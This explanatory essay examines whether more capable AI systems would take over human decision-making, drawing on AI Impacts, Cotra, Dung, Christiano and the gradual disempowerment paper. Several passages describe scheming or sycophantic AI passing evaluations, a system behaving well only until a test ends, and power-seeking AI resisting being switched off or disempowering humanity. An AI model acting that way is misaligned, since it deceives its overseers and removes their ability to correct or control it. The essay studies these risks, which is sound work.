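# Whether more capable AI systems would displace humans from decision-making, and whether that differs from one generation succeeding another

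## What it would mean for humans to lose control of decisions

Writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what happens to humans once AI systems make better decisions than people do. One camp holds that such systems will come to make most decisions and control most resources, leaving humans dependent and marginal. The other replies that every generation loses control to more capable successors with different values, and that AI systems would succeed humanity in the same sense, as what the roboticist Hans Moravec called its "mind children". Both camps are describing displacement, in which decisions pass from humans to AI systems, whether people hand them over or the systems take them.

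*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the worry that AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions, so most decisions will go to them. Humans would then lose control of the future, which would probably be bad for them. Whether handing over most decisions would mean losing control depends on how much people give up when they let a machine decide, and "displacement" can mean giving up at least three different amounts.

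### Three meanings of displacement

Suppose a furniture maker with two hundred employees installs an AI system. In the first year, the system drafts purchase orders, price lists and shortlists of job applicants, and a manager reads each draft, corrects some and signs. The AI does the work, and several clerks may lose their jobs, but the manager still decides what the firm buys and whom it hires. A manager who signs four hundred drafts a day without reading them is no longer making these decisions, even if the job description requires it.

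By the sixth year, the system's drafts have proved better than the managers' corrections, so the firm stops requiring a manager's signature. The system now picks the timber supplier, sets the price of a table each morning and decides whom to interview. Managers get a weekly summary and keep the final say. They can reverse any of these choices, cap the prices or switch to a competitor's system, and once or twice a year they do.

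In year fifteen the directors still have the same formal rights, but the people who knew how to price a table have left, and the firm never trained replacements. The suppliers' own AI systems deal with the firm's system thousands of times a day, at a pace no human buyer could match. The bank set its loan terms on the assumption that the system stays in charge. When the system proposes closing the oldest workshop, the directors dislike the plan but cannot tell whether it is a mistake, because their only analysis comes from the system. A month without the system would also bankrupt the firm, so they approve the closure. AI now has the final say, although no law has changed and no machine has refused an order.

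Year six differs from year fifteen in who would prevail in a disagreement if the people insisted. The number of decisions that AI makes does not settle that. The firm could leave ninety-nine decisions in a hundred to the system and still have real power to veto any of them. It could also reserve the largest decisions for the board, but with the board able only to ratify what the system prepares.

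The claim that humans will lose control is also a claim about scale. It means that people will be unable to overrule the AI systems in most firms, governments and armies, so that no one outside is left to step in. If only one furniture maker could not overrule its system, courts, regulators and rival firms could still act against the company, and its failure would do humanity little harm.

### The terms of the dispute

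Delegation means letting another party decide while keeping the power to check, overrule or dismiss it. The furniture maker of year six delegates, and so does a patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut. AI Impacts lists the objection that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. A satellite navigation system picks the route, but the driver picks the destination and can ignore a bad route. People can also lose one of these powers while keeping the others. In year fifteen the directors could still legally dismiss the system, but they could no longer check it, so they never had good grounds for dismissing it.

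Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It is relative when humans stay well off while their share of influence shrinks, and absolute when they can no longer secure basic needs. Disempowerment can be severe in relative terms without being absolute. Suppose the world's output grows tenfold while the share that humans direct falls from all of it to a fifth. People then command twice as many resources as before, but AI systems direct four times as much as people do. Whether someone considers that a good outcome depends on whether they care more about living standards or about who makes the decisions.

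This section is about humans as a whole losing control. If the founder's family used the AI system to run the firm without staff and grew very rich, the clerks would have lost influence to other humans. This is called power concentration, which means that a few people come to hold control, and a perfectly obedient AI system can cause it.

Alignment is the degree to which a system does what humans want. The term applies to institutions as well as machines, so a tax office that exists mainly to keep its own staff employed is poorly aligned. Alignment is separate from control. If a well-aligned system had the final say, people would get what they want, but they would have no way to insist on it if the system changed. A sytem that is badly aligned causes problems, but its owners can correct or replace it if they have only delegated decisions to it.

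An AI system is power-seeking when it acts to gain resources or control beyond what people gave it. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the expectation of such behaviour to two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first stated explicitly. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's capability and its goals are logically independent, so high intelligence does not guarantee decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any intelligent system is likely to adopt certain intermediate goals, because these help with nearly any final goal. For example, a system told to raise furniture profits would do better with a larger budget and worse if a manager switched it off, even though nobody programmed it to value a larger budget or staying on.

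The strength of such tendencies is debatable. Vold and Harris discuss self-improvement, which Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro both expect of advanced systems. The philosopher David Chalmers points out that a system might calculate that the drawbacks outweigh the gains, or that designers might build it without the motive to improve itself, or with a stronger motive against doing so. In any case, displacement does not require power-seeking. The furniture maker's system never sought power, yet the directors lost the final say through a series of sensible efficiency measures.

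### How control passes between human generations

Ordinary succession is the passing of wealth, offices and cultural influence from one human generation to the next. Suppose the same furniture maker uses no AI, and the founder's daughter joins at twenty-five to draft the purchase orders. At forty-five she runs the firm and her father comes in on Fridays. He keeps a majority of the voting shares until he dies at eighty-six, so she doesn't have the final say until then. Work, choices and final say pass to her in the same order as they did to the machine, over about forty years.

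Across a whole society, control passes from one generation to the next through several mechanisms that work at different speeds. Property passes largely at death, under wills and inheritance law, often to heirs who are well into middle age. Offices change hands through elections, fixed terms and retirement ages. Offices without a fixed term, such as federal judgeships in the United States, open when the holder dies or retires.

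Voting power passes from one generation to the next without anyone deciding to transfer it. Each year, a new cohort reaches voting age and some of the oldest voters die. In a country where people vote from eighteen and live to about eighty, the electorate replaces itself in roughly sixty years, about a sixth each decade.

Culture passes from one generation to the next with no single moment of transfer. Young people take up different manners, faiths and tastes, and in time they become the teachers, editors and parents. Much of the resulting change is value drift, a change in a population's values over time that its earlier members did not choose. Many people born in 1900 would have objected to the sexual morals of 1970, but those still alive had little influence over them.

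By the time one generation has fully succeeded another, the older generation are mostly dead or retired. They have usually spent decades alongside their successors, whom they raised, taught, hired or voted for. Unlike ordinary succession, coups and conquests often replace rulers within days, while those rulers are still in their prime.

If decisions passed to AI systems within twenty years, most of the people who lost control of them would still be alive and of working age. Their children would not take over from them, as they would have under ordinary generational succession.

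### Butler and Turing

The idea that machines might succeed humanity is older than the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, who later became a well-known novelist. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler (1863) asks what sort of creature will rule the earth after humans, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

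The mechanism he describes is a kind of evolution. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, so usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He predicts that as people go on giving machines more power and more capacity to regulate themselves, humans will in the course of ages become the inferior race, and will be to machines what "the horse and the dog are to man".

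Butler did not expect machines to be cruel to people, because they would need people to build, fuel and repair them, much as people need livestock. He thought humans would probably be better off as domestic animals than in their present wild state. In today's terms, he was describing relative disempowerment. He added that this protection might not last, because machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, and people have an interest in helping them do so.

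Butler ends the letter by demanding that people destroy every machine immediately. He says that any objection that this is impossible proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

Butler was too quick to infer control from dependence. People could not give up wheat without mass starvation, yet wheat does not control them. Depending on a thing puts people under its control only if the thing also makes choices, which no machine of 1863 did in any serious sense. But Butler did see that people can lose control without any revolt by the machines, by accepting dependence one convenience at a time.

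It is also hard to say how seriously he meant the letter, which looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines". Two years later, in the same newspaper, he instead described machines as extensions of the human body that add to human powers. He returned to the subject in three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), under the title "The Book of the Machines".

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing considered what would follow if people built thinking machines. He expected resistance from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He also expected the machines to surpass human powers before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to "take control" eventually, as Butler's novel had suggested.

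Turing's remark emphasizes the machines' superior ability rather than the human dependence emphasized in Butler's letter, and the present argument also starts from superior ability. In his brief remark, Turing did not explain how greater intelligence would lead to control, or whether machines would seize control or humans would hand it to them. According to Vold and Harris, academics gave such concerns little attention for many years, until interest rose sharply in roughly the decade before 2021.

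### Why the question is live

The question has become practical because AI systems can now carry out long pieces of work on their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this "time horizon", put OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes. METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), on 20 November 2026. According to the news outlet The Information, as relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update's main result is that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length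 doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The set of tasks has changed since 2025, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but that change is far too small to explain all of the growth. Models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday work is also harder for these systems than test tasks with clear success criteria. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This puts the agents' time horizon on that work at about three hours, far short of a week.

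## The argument that decisions will pass to whoever decides best

An AI system that can finish a week of software work may still choose worse than the person who assigned it. The main argument that humans will lose control starts from a later point, at which AI systems choose better than people in most matters of importance. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set it out in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The argument has five steps:

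1. AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. People therefore hand most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems can often take further decisions that nobody gave them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future.
5. A future that humans do not control is bad by human values.

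The shorter version in AI Impacts' list of ten arguments lacks the third step, so it covers only the decisions that people hand over. Grace, Young and Hart say the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo probably endorse the argument. Young puts his average confidence that they do at 80%.

### What AI would have to be better at

Grace and her co-authors note that greater speed or lower cost might support the first step of the argument as well as better judgment would. An insurer may well choose a system that judges claims slightly worse than a human adjuster if it costs a hundredth as much.

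There must also be room to improve on what people already do. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls this "headroom" and points out that some tasks have almost none. Nobody can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe. Weather is chaotic, so even a far more intelligent forecaster might not see much further ahead than today's meteorologists. But in a contest, such as a lawsuit or a price war, a small edge over the opponent can settle the outcome. The edge cancels out once both sides have it, as when brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers. Society gains little from such a race, but neither side can go back to human lawyers without putting itself at a disadvantage. People would therefore find it hardest to keep decisions for themselves in contests.

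### The reviewer who costs 150 correct decisions

Suppose a bank's AI system judges 1,000 loan applications and gets 950 right. The employee who reviews its work would get 800 right on her own. If she overrules the system whenever they disagree, every final decision is hers, so the bank gets only 800 right and also pays her salary. A rival bank without a reviewer makes better loans and can charge less for them. Eventually the first bank has to stop using a reviewer too, even if its directors would rather keep one.

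A sensible reviewer would overrule the system less often. If each application needs a yes or a no, and the two make their mistakes independently, they disagree in 230 cases. She is right in 40 of these and the system in 190. If she overruled the system only in those 40, the bank would get 990 decisions right, compared with 950 for the system alone. She helps as long as more than half of her overrulings are correct, but to achieve that she must be good at judging when the system is wrong. If the system improves to 990 correct decisions, she is right in only 8 of 206 disagreements, and finding those 8 may cost the bank more than it gains by correcting them.

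The example also works only if the bank and the system have the same aims. Here "right" means that the decision made money for the bank. If the reviewer also cares whether a town keeps its only bakery, some of her 200 "mistakes" are choices she would defend, and the bank's decisions will no longer reflect that concern once it replaces her. A system with aims of its own is a worse problem, because it could be right in 950 routine cases and wrong in exactly the 50 where a wrong answer benefits it.

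The bank must also be able to see the errors. It can see which of its loans were bad, because the borrowers default, but it cannot see which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. A mistaken decision to build a dam or join a war may take thirty years to show, and even then people may disagree about whether it was a mistake. The size of errors matters too, since two hundred mistakes at $1,000 each cost far less than fifty mistakes that include one costing $1 million.

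People have a reason not to let an AI system make decisions when they can't check its record. Grace argues that an employer who can't confirm that a system performs well should prefer a human, even if the system is just as good. She thinks a large enough advantage could outweigh this. Competition may also favour systems that only look accurate, since customers and shareholders reward what they can observe.

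Chief executives could face the same pressure. A reader commenting on *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an essay by an AI researcher, imagines a board that gives its chief executive an AI adviser. Each time the executive overrules the adviser and turns out to be wrong, the shareholders trust the adviser more, because they care about results and not the executive's pride. But they can tell who was right only when the results are quick and clear enough.

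### Decisions that nobody handed over

In a 2024 passage that AI Impacts quotes, Ngo describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, might end up making decisions that people never meant to give it. AGI assistants could manipulate their users emotionally and feed them biased information. People would also delegate more and more to them, including the design of the next AI systems, until the assistants effectively controlled large corporations. As an early example of AI's persuasive power, Ngo cites the many users who feel romantically attached to chatbots such as Replika.

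A system would need the inclination as well as the skill to act outside its instructions. Grace doubts that every useful system would have that inclination. She imagines one that works to make Walmart profitable as a good employee would, planning and forecasting, without seizing every opportunity to raise profits. It has a goal in an ordinary sense but does not search for strange new ways to reach it. If most AI systems were like this, they would make mainly the decisions people had given them, and people could choose where to stop delegating.

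### The heir and the child monarch

The bank's reviewer could at least count some of the system's mistakes. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) describes an eight-year-old who can't. He inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to guide him. He must hire a grown-up to run the company, using an interview or work trial that he designs himself.

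Cotra sorts the applicants into three types. Saints want to look after the boy's long-term interests. Sycophants want to please him now, or to follow the letter of his instructions regardless of the later consequences. Schemers want the company for their own purposes. A clever sycophant or schemer can tell what an eight-year-old wants to hear, so all three types may do equally well in the interview. In a 2023 version that AI Impacts quotes, Cotra adds that even references might not help him.

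The boy stands for the people who train AI systems more capable than themselves. They reward behaviour that looks good to them, and the reward is the same whether a system shares their aims or has only learned what they like to see. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* also uses the analogy to illustrate why a safety method that works now may fail on much stronger systems, since people have never dealt with anything vastly more capable than humans.

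Cotra's analogy is too pessimistic in one respect, because her applicants arrive with their characters already formed, while developers shape the systems they train. Developers can also repeat a test thousands of times, give the same system different temptations and use one system to check another. This testing helps only if it reveals more about a system than the boy's interviews reveal about an applicant, and a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends.

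A child monarch is in a similar position, except that the adults are already in charge. Laws go out in the child's name, but a regent or council decides what they contain. Holding the title by law does not determine whether the child will ever rule. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and his mother and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him. When Mazarin died in 1661, Louis, then twenty-two, took over the government himself. Edward V of England was twelve when he inherited the throne in April 1483, with his uncle Richard as protector, but by the end of June Richard had become king.

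A regency normally ends because the child grows up, and Cotra's heir needs a manager only until he can lead the company himself. Humans would not outgrow their need for AI managers, because AI systems would keep improving while people stayed much as they are. The comparison also reverses the roles in Moravec's picture of mind children, since here humans are the children and own a fortune they cannot manage.

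### Christiano and Dung on how control is lost

In a 2014 statement that AI Impacts quotes, Paul Christiano expects direct human control to become increasingly difficult once machines do "nearly all productive work, including management, investment, and the design of new machines". His argument does not depend on any AI scheming to take control. Design matters most of these kinds of work, because people who no longer design the machines have less say over what later machines are like. *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (Christiano, 2014) predicts that growth will accelerate, probably at least tenfold, that human wages will fall, probably to very low levels, and that human values will no longer be the only values shaping the future.

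Christiano described the outcome as a matter of degree in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He imagined an AI system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish, with the future being some compromise between the two. The more competent AI systems are relative to humans, the worse that compromise may be for humans, and in the extreme nearly everything becomes paperclips.

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues for something more drastic, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He arranges his premises so that the conclusion follows strictly from them:

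- By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower it.
- If humanity can build such AI, someone will, because the commercial and military rewards are large and the means will spread to many companies and states.
- Some of this AI will be misaligned with its designers' goals.
- Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.
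- It will succeed. This is nearly true by definition, since Dung calls an AI capable of something only if it would succeed on trying.

Dung invites readers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. Someone who gives each of the first four an 80% chance, given the ones before it, must give the conclusion a chance of at least about 41% (0.8⁴). The true figure could be higher because disempowerment could also happen in other ways, for example if a terrorist deliberately released a destructive system.

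Dung's argument requires some AI system to try to take power, whereas the bank's reviewer loses her job without any system wanting it. Dung admits that his inference is less secure if AI minds turn out as messy as human ones, with many conflicting drives. He answers that the goals of a messy mind would be hard to predict, and that only a small fraction of possible goals involve human wellbeing. This answer is weak because developers do not choose goals at random. They train systems on human writing and human approval. That training may fail, but counting possible goals is a poor way to estimate how often.

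### If AI gains power, do humans lose it?

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, shows that one party has power over people only if others lack it, but that many parties can gain the power to get things done at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too. The fourth step can seem obvious because people often think of all power as the first kind. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the ability to get things done, so it doesn't immediately follow that humans would lose anything.

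Humans lose if resources are scarce, or if AI systems use their new abilities to control people or reshape the world. Bales thinks severe losses are most likely when a system's goals are long-term, large-scale and impossible to satisfy fully. For example, a system that advises on one stock trade within the next minute has little reason to seek control of civilisation, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, has more reason to do so.

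Bales also distinguishes two losses that the word "control" can cover. People might lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, or humanity might lose its influence over the course of civilisation. He calls the second loss disenfranchisement. He imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Those humans could live well but have no say in most of what happens. The fourth step requires only disenfranchisement, which could also occur without any AI seeking power, if institutions stopped depending on people. Bales finds the case for the more radical forms of disempowerment speculative.

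*Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* objects that humans cannot lose control of the future because they do not have it. It describes humanity as "a weird mess of conflicting incentives" that nobody steers. This is partly true, since nobody planned the Industrial Revolution or the present climate. But people can have influence without a common plan. Voters remove governments, workers strike and customers leave, and these work because someone needs their votes, labour or money.

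Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, suggests why losing influence to AI might matter more than earlier losses did. Who held wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on the world today. He sees a good chance that AI will change this, so that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives could have very long-lasting consequences. If so, people who lost influence then could not count on later upheavals to restore it.

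### Software, other kinds of power, and corporations

Grace, Young and Hart list one main counterargument, the objection from superior software. Calculators have been better than accountants at arithmetic for half a century, yet accountants still decide what to add up. This is real evidence, but it concerns software that answers questions people have framed. An accountant knows what a correct sum is and can check one by hand. If a system chooses which business a company should be in, the company's owner has much less left to decide and no easy way to check the system's choice.

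Grace adds that people keep getting better tools. An AI artist of late 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of 2022 with an image generator. If people with good tools stay close behind autonomous systems, there is less pressure to hand decisions over. A reader replied under Grace's post that if AI is better than a human, two AI systems should beat a human working with one. In the bank example, the weaker human partner still helps if she makes different mistakes from the system and knows when to speak up, but she becomes a burden once she cannot tell which of its decisions to challenge.

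Competence is also only one source of power. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty matter too, and AI systems start with few of these. Grace cites estimates that a person with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than a person of average intelligence. Much of what people can do comes from the society around them. An ordinary American can order drinks from across the ocean, while a Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. As long as AI systems earn no wages and own no property, the proceeds of their work go to their human owners.

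These points count strongly against the idea that one clever machine could quickly overpower the world, but less against the reviewer's fate. An investor who lets an AI system manage a fund keeps the money but gives up the decisions, and the system acts with the investor's wealth, legal rights and reputation. AI systems would also be numerous. Dung points out that training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who can train one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at drawing on society's knowledge and at coordinating.

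The argument also seems to apply equally to corporations, which are more competent than any individual, pursue their own goals and gather power. They cause harm, but few people expect them to end human control of the future. Grace makes this objection to a related argument about highly capable AI systems with bad goals, but it easily extends to the argument about decisions. She adds that if corporations are safe because they consist of humans, or because they are not clever or coherent enough, then those features need to be part of the argument about AI.

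Corporations consist of humans, and that matters. A board that orders something monstrous needs managers, engineers and clerks to carry it out, and some of them will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. A company staffed by AI systems lacks that check, unless the systems would also refuse. The record of corporations is therefore much less reassuring about organisations that have replaced their people with AI than about those that still employ them.

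AI Impacts also draws a more hopeful lesson from companies. People keep companies from overpowering them partly by tracking which ones they can trust and making them compete for customers, and they could do the same with AI systems. This would work well against careless or dishonest products whose faults customers can discover. It would help Cotra's eight-year-old less, because he has many applicants competing for the job but can't tell them apart.

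### Whether a future outside human control would be bad

Turing said that people should expect machines to take control, but he did not claim that this would be bad. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, quote his remark and add that this is risky because the machines "may not share our values". They think the change could be sudden if AI repeatedly improves itself, or if the software for general intelligence is so hard to write that a great deal of cheap computing power is available to run it by the time someone succeeds.

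Humans could lose control without getting a bad future, since well-aligned systems with the final say could still bring about a good one. Humans who kept full control could also destroy themselves in a nuclear war. An argument that losing control would lead to a bad future therefore needs a further claim about what the AI systems would value.

Grace questions how much AI systems' values would have to differ from ours to do serious harm. People already disagree about values, and would probably still disagree after long reflection. If an AI system's values fell within the human range, a future under its control should be no worse, on average, than one under some other person's control. So proving that developers cannot align AI perfectly would not be enough to show that serious harm would follow. The system's values would have to differ from ours by more than people's values differ from each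 other, and nobody knows how close they need to be to avoid serious harm.

People who see AI systems as humanity's successors can accept that these systems will make better decisions than humans, be given most decisions and end up in control, and still deny that anything has gone wrong. A first-century Roman senator would have found much of modern Italy impious and disorderly, and he has no control over it, but few people conclude that the last two thousand years were a disaster. If losing control to successors with different values were enough to make a future bad, every generation's future would be bad.

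The two AI Impacts versions also have different conclusions. In the shorter one, a future without human control is probably "bad for humans", while in the five-step one it is bad "according to human values". If humans slowly dwindled while AI systems filled the galaxy with music, friendship and discovery, that would be bad for humans, but some people would count it a success by their own values, much as a dying parent can be glad about a future they won't be part of.

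## The argument that humans lose influence even if no AI seeks power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Companies, governments and audiences would each turn to AI because it served them better than people did. Society would then depend less and less on people, and its institutions would have less reason to look after them. This differs from Dung's argument, which requires an AI system that tries to take power, and from Cotra's, in which a young heir is in danger only if he hires someone with the wrong motives.

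The six authors, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, released the paper in January 2025. That July the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, as a position paper, a type of paper that argues for a view. The argument consists of six claims:

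1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and also because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
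4. Where the systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough together, humans become disempowered and may eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Historians and economists can test the claims about how societies work now. The claim about what would happen if societies stopped needing people is a prediction, because no economy, army or culture has ever run without them. Kulveit and colleagues support this prediction with reasoning and partial parallels, such as states that rely on oil revenue.

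### Influence that comes from being needed

People exert explicit influence when they deliberately try to steer an institution, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. They have implicit influence when an institution relies on their labour and thought, whether or not they try to steer it. A nurse who never votes or joins a union still has some implicit influence, because her hospital must offer pay and hours she will accept and her government collects more tax if she is healthy and well trained. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence does more than explicit influence to keep institutions serving people, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

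Much of people's explicit influence also depends on their being needed. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to withhold, which most people get by working. Voting is the main exception, since citizens have the same vote whether or not they have a job.

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, defended the paper in August 2025 in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that even the worst governments have killed only a small fraction of their people. This is too comforting, because Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, which he mentions as the probable record, caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of the population. Slave owners also needed the people who grew their cotton and sugar, and treated them with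 great cruelty. The owners had a reason to keep enslaved people alive and working, but enslaved people had little say because they could not safely leave or refuse. So being needed protects people mainly when they can also withhold what others need.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the first claim. It points out that the argument assumes institutions are aligned enough today for people to correct them, and that a wrong estimate of that alignment would affect every later step. Kulveit and colleagues say only that institutions satisfy people to some degree. If they overestimate that degree, people have less influence to lose but are also less able to stop the loss.

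### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. About 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. The first figure measures how output is used and the second measures who earns the income from it, so they are not shares of a single total. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. For example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because they want her money, which she earns by doing work that someone else wants.

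If AI systems did the work, companies would by default stop paying workers. Coffee might become cheaper to produce, but companies would have little reason to produce it for people who could not pay for it. People would also lose their explicit influence over business. A company with a bad reputation may now struggle to hire good staff, but once AI systems did the work, it could buy the same labour as every other company.

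Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through electrification and the spread of computers, which a sceptic could take as evidence that machines do not push people out of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, leaving people free to move to harder work, while AI may be able to do the harder work too. The economic part of their argument depends on that forecast. If people remain better than AI at enough valuable work, companies will still compete to hire them and they will still earn wages.

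The bank in the previous section dropped its human reviewer because she made its loans worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures to replace people, which would apply even if people were still about as good as AI. An employer pays payroll taxes and must obey minimum wage and safety laws for human staff, but few such rules cover AI. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while each new surgeon needs years of training. A student who thinks AI will read X-rays by the time she qualifies may also decide not to become a radiologist. Hospitals then have fewer radiologists to choose from and a stronger reason to buy the AI system, even if it is not yet as good as she would have been.

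Wages may be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues draw on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh for a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. A decade of rising pay would fit both their prediction and the view that AI helps workers equally well.

### A falling share of a rising income

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, disempowerment is only relative. People could then grow richer while losing influence, for example if human-held income started at 100 and grew 3% a year while AI-held income started at 1 and grew 30% a year.

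| Year | Human-held income | AI-held income | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 134 | 14 | 91% |
| 20 | 181 | 190 | 49% |
| 30 | 243 | 2,620 | 8% |

People's income more than doubles over the thirty years and never falls. For the first ten years, hardly anyone would notice a change in who directs the economy. The human share of total income then drops from 91% to 8% in twenty years. These growth rates are invented, and the timing depends heavily on them. If AI-held income grew 10% a year, it would take about seventy years to overtake human income.

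The example assumes that AI-held income belongs to no human. If people owned all the AI systems and received their profits, human income in year thirty would be 2,863 and the human share would still be 100%. For income to be AI-held, the law might have to let AI systems own property, or a company might have to spend all its profits on more computing power, with no person able to withdraw them. Duvenaud thinks people are unlikely to deny AI systems legal personhood forever once those systems are the most productive and charismatic participants in society. He admits such scenarios are "very fuzzy and far into the future".

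Duvenaud also doubts that legal ownership would protect people for long. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. As far as he understands, aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. The example is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment, since few aristocrats went hungry. He discussed the erosion of property rights again that December in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (2025).

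Rising prices could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. Suppose that in year zero people spend 30 of their 100 on food, housing and energy. If AI companies bid up the price of land and power until these necessities cost ten times as much in year thirty, the same purchases cost 300, but people have only 243. Kulveit and colleagues expect that in such an economy anything requiring only thought could be very cheap. People might have unlimited entertainment but be unable to afford a home.

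Duvenaud imagines a family living comfortably on an acre of land while the machine economy grows around them. Eventually the government sees the family as wasteful, because the same land and energy could run millions of digital minds. He compares this with property taxes, which already push some older people out of large houses to make room for families. Wiblin objected that space contains so many resources that leaving the Earth to humans would mean giving up almost nothing. Duvenaud replied that someone would need to be able to promise this on everyone's behalf. A city with a single government can protect the forest where monkeys live. Without a single government, whoever lives next to the forest gains by clearing a little more of it, even if there is plenty of empty land elsewhere.

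### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave rulers a reason to educate their subjects and give them rights. Duvenaud, drawing on the political scientist Allan Dafoe, gives the example of Prussia, which began to educate its citizens in the 1700s because mass armies with muskets were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and those armies needed educated men. The elite disliked the change but had to keep up with rival states. The chronology is loose, since knights had lost their military importance well before then, but military competition did push many states to invest in their populations.

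States that live mainly on oil income, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test of what happens when a government needs its people less. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the public, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues think a government that lived on taxes from AI companies could become similarly unresponsive to its citizens. Duvenaud mentions Saudi Arabia, where many relatives of the princes hold comfortable posts that they can lose if they cause trouble.

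He also mentions Norway, which shared its oil wealth widely under a strong democratic government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so the effect of such income seems to depend on the institutions in place when it arrives. That is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway still needs its citizens to work, teach and serve in the army, so it does not show how a democracy would fare if it did not need its citizens for these things.

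Human soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A general who wants to overthrow the government has to persuade many other officers, any of whom might have him arrested. If a few administrators controlled an army of robots, they would need nobody else's agreement, and power would be concentrated among them. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about states that no human effectively steers, because officials rely on AI systems to run the administration and can check those systems only with more AI.

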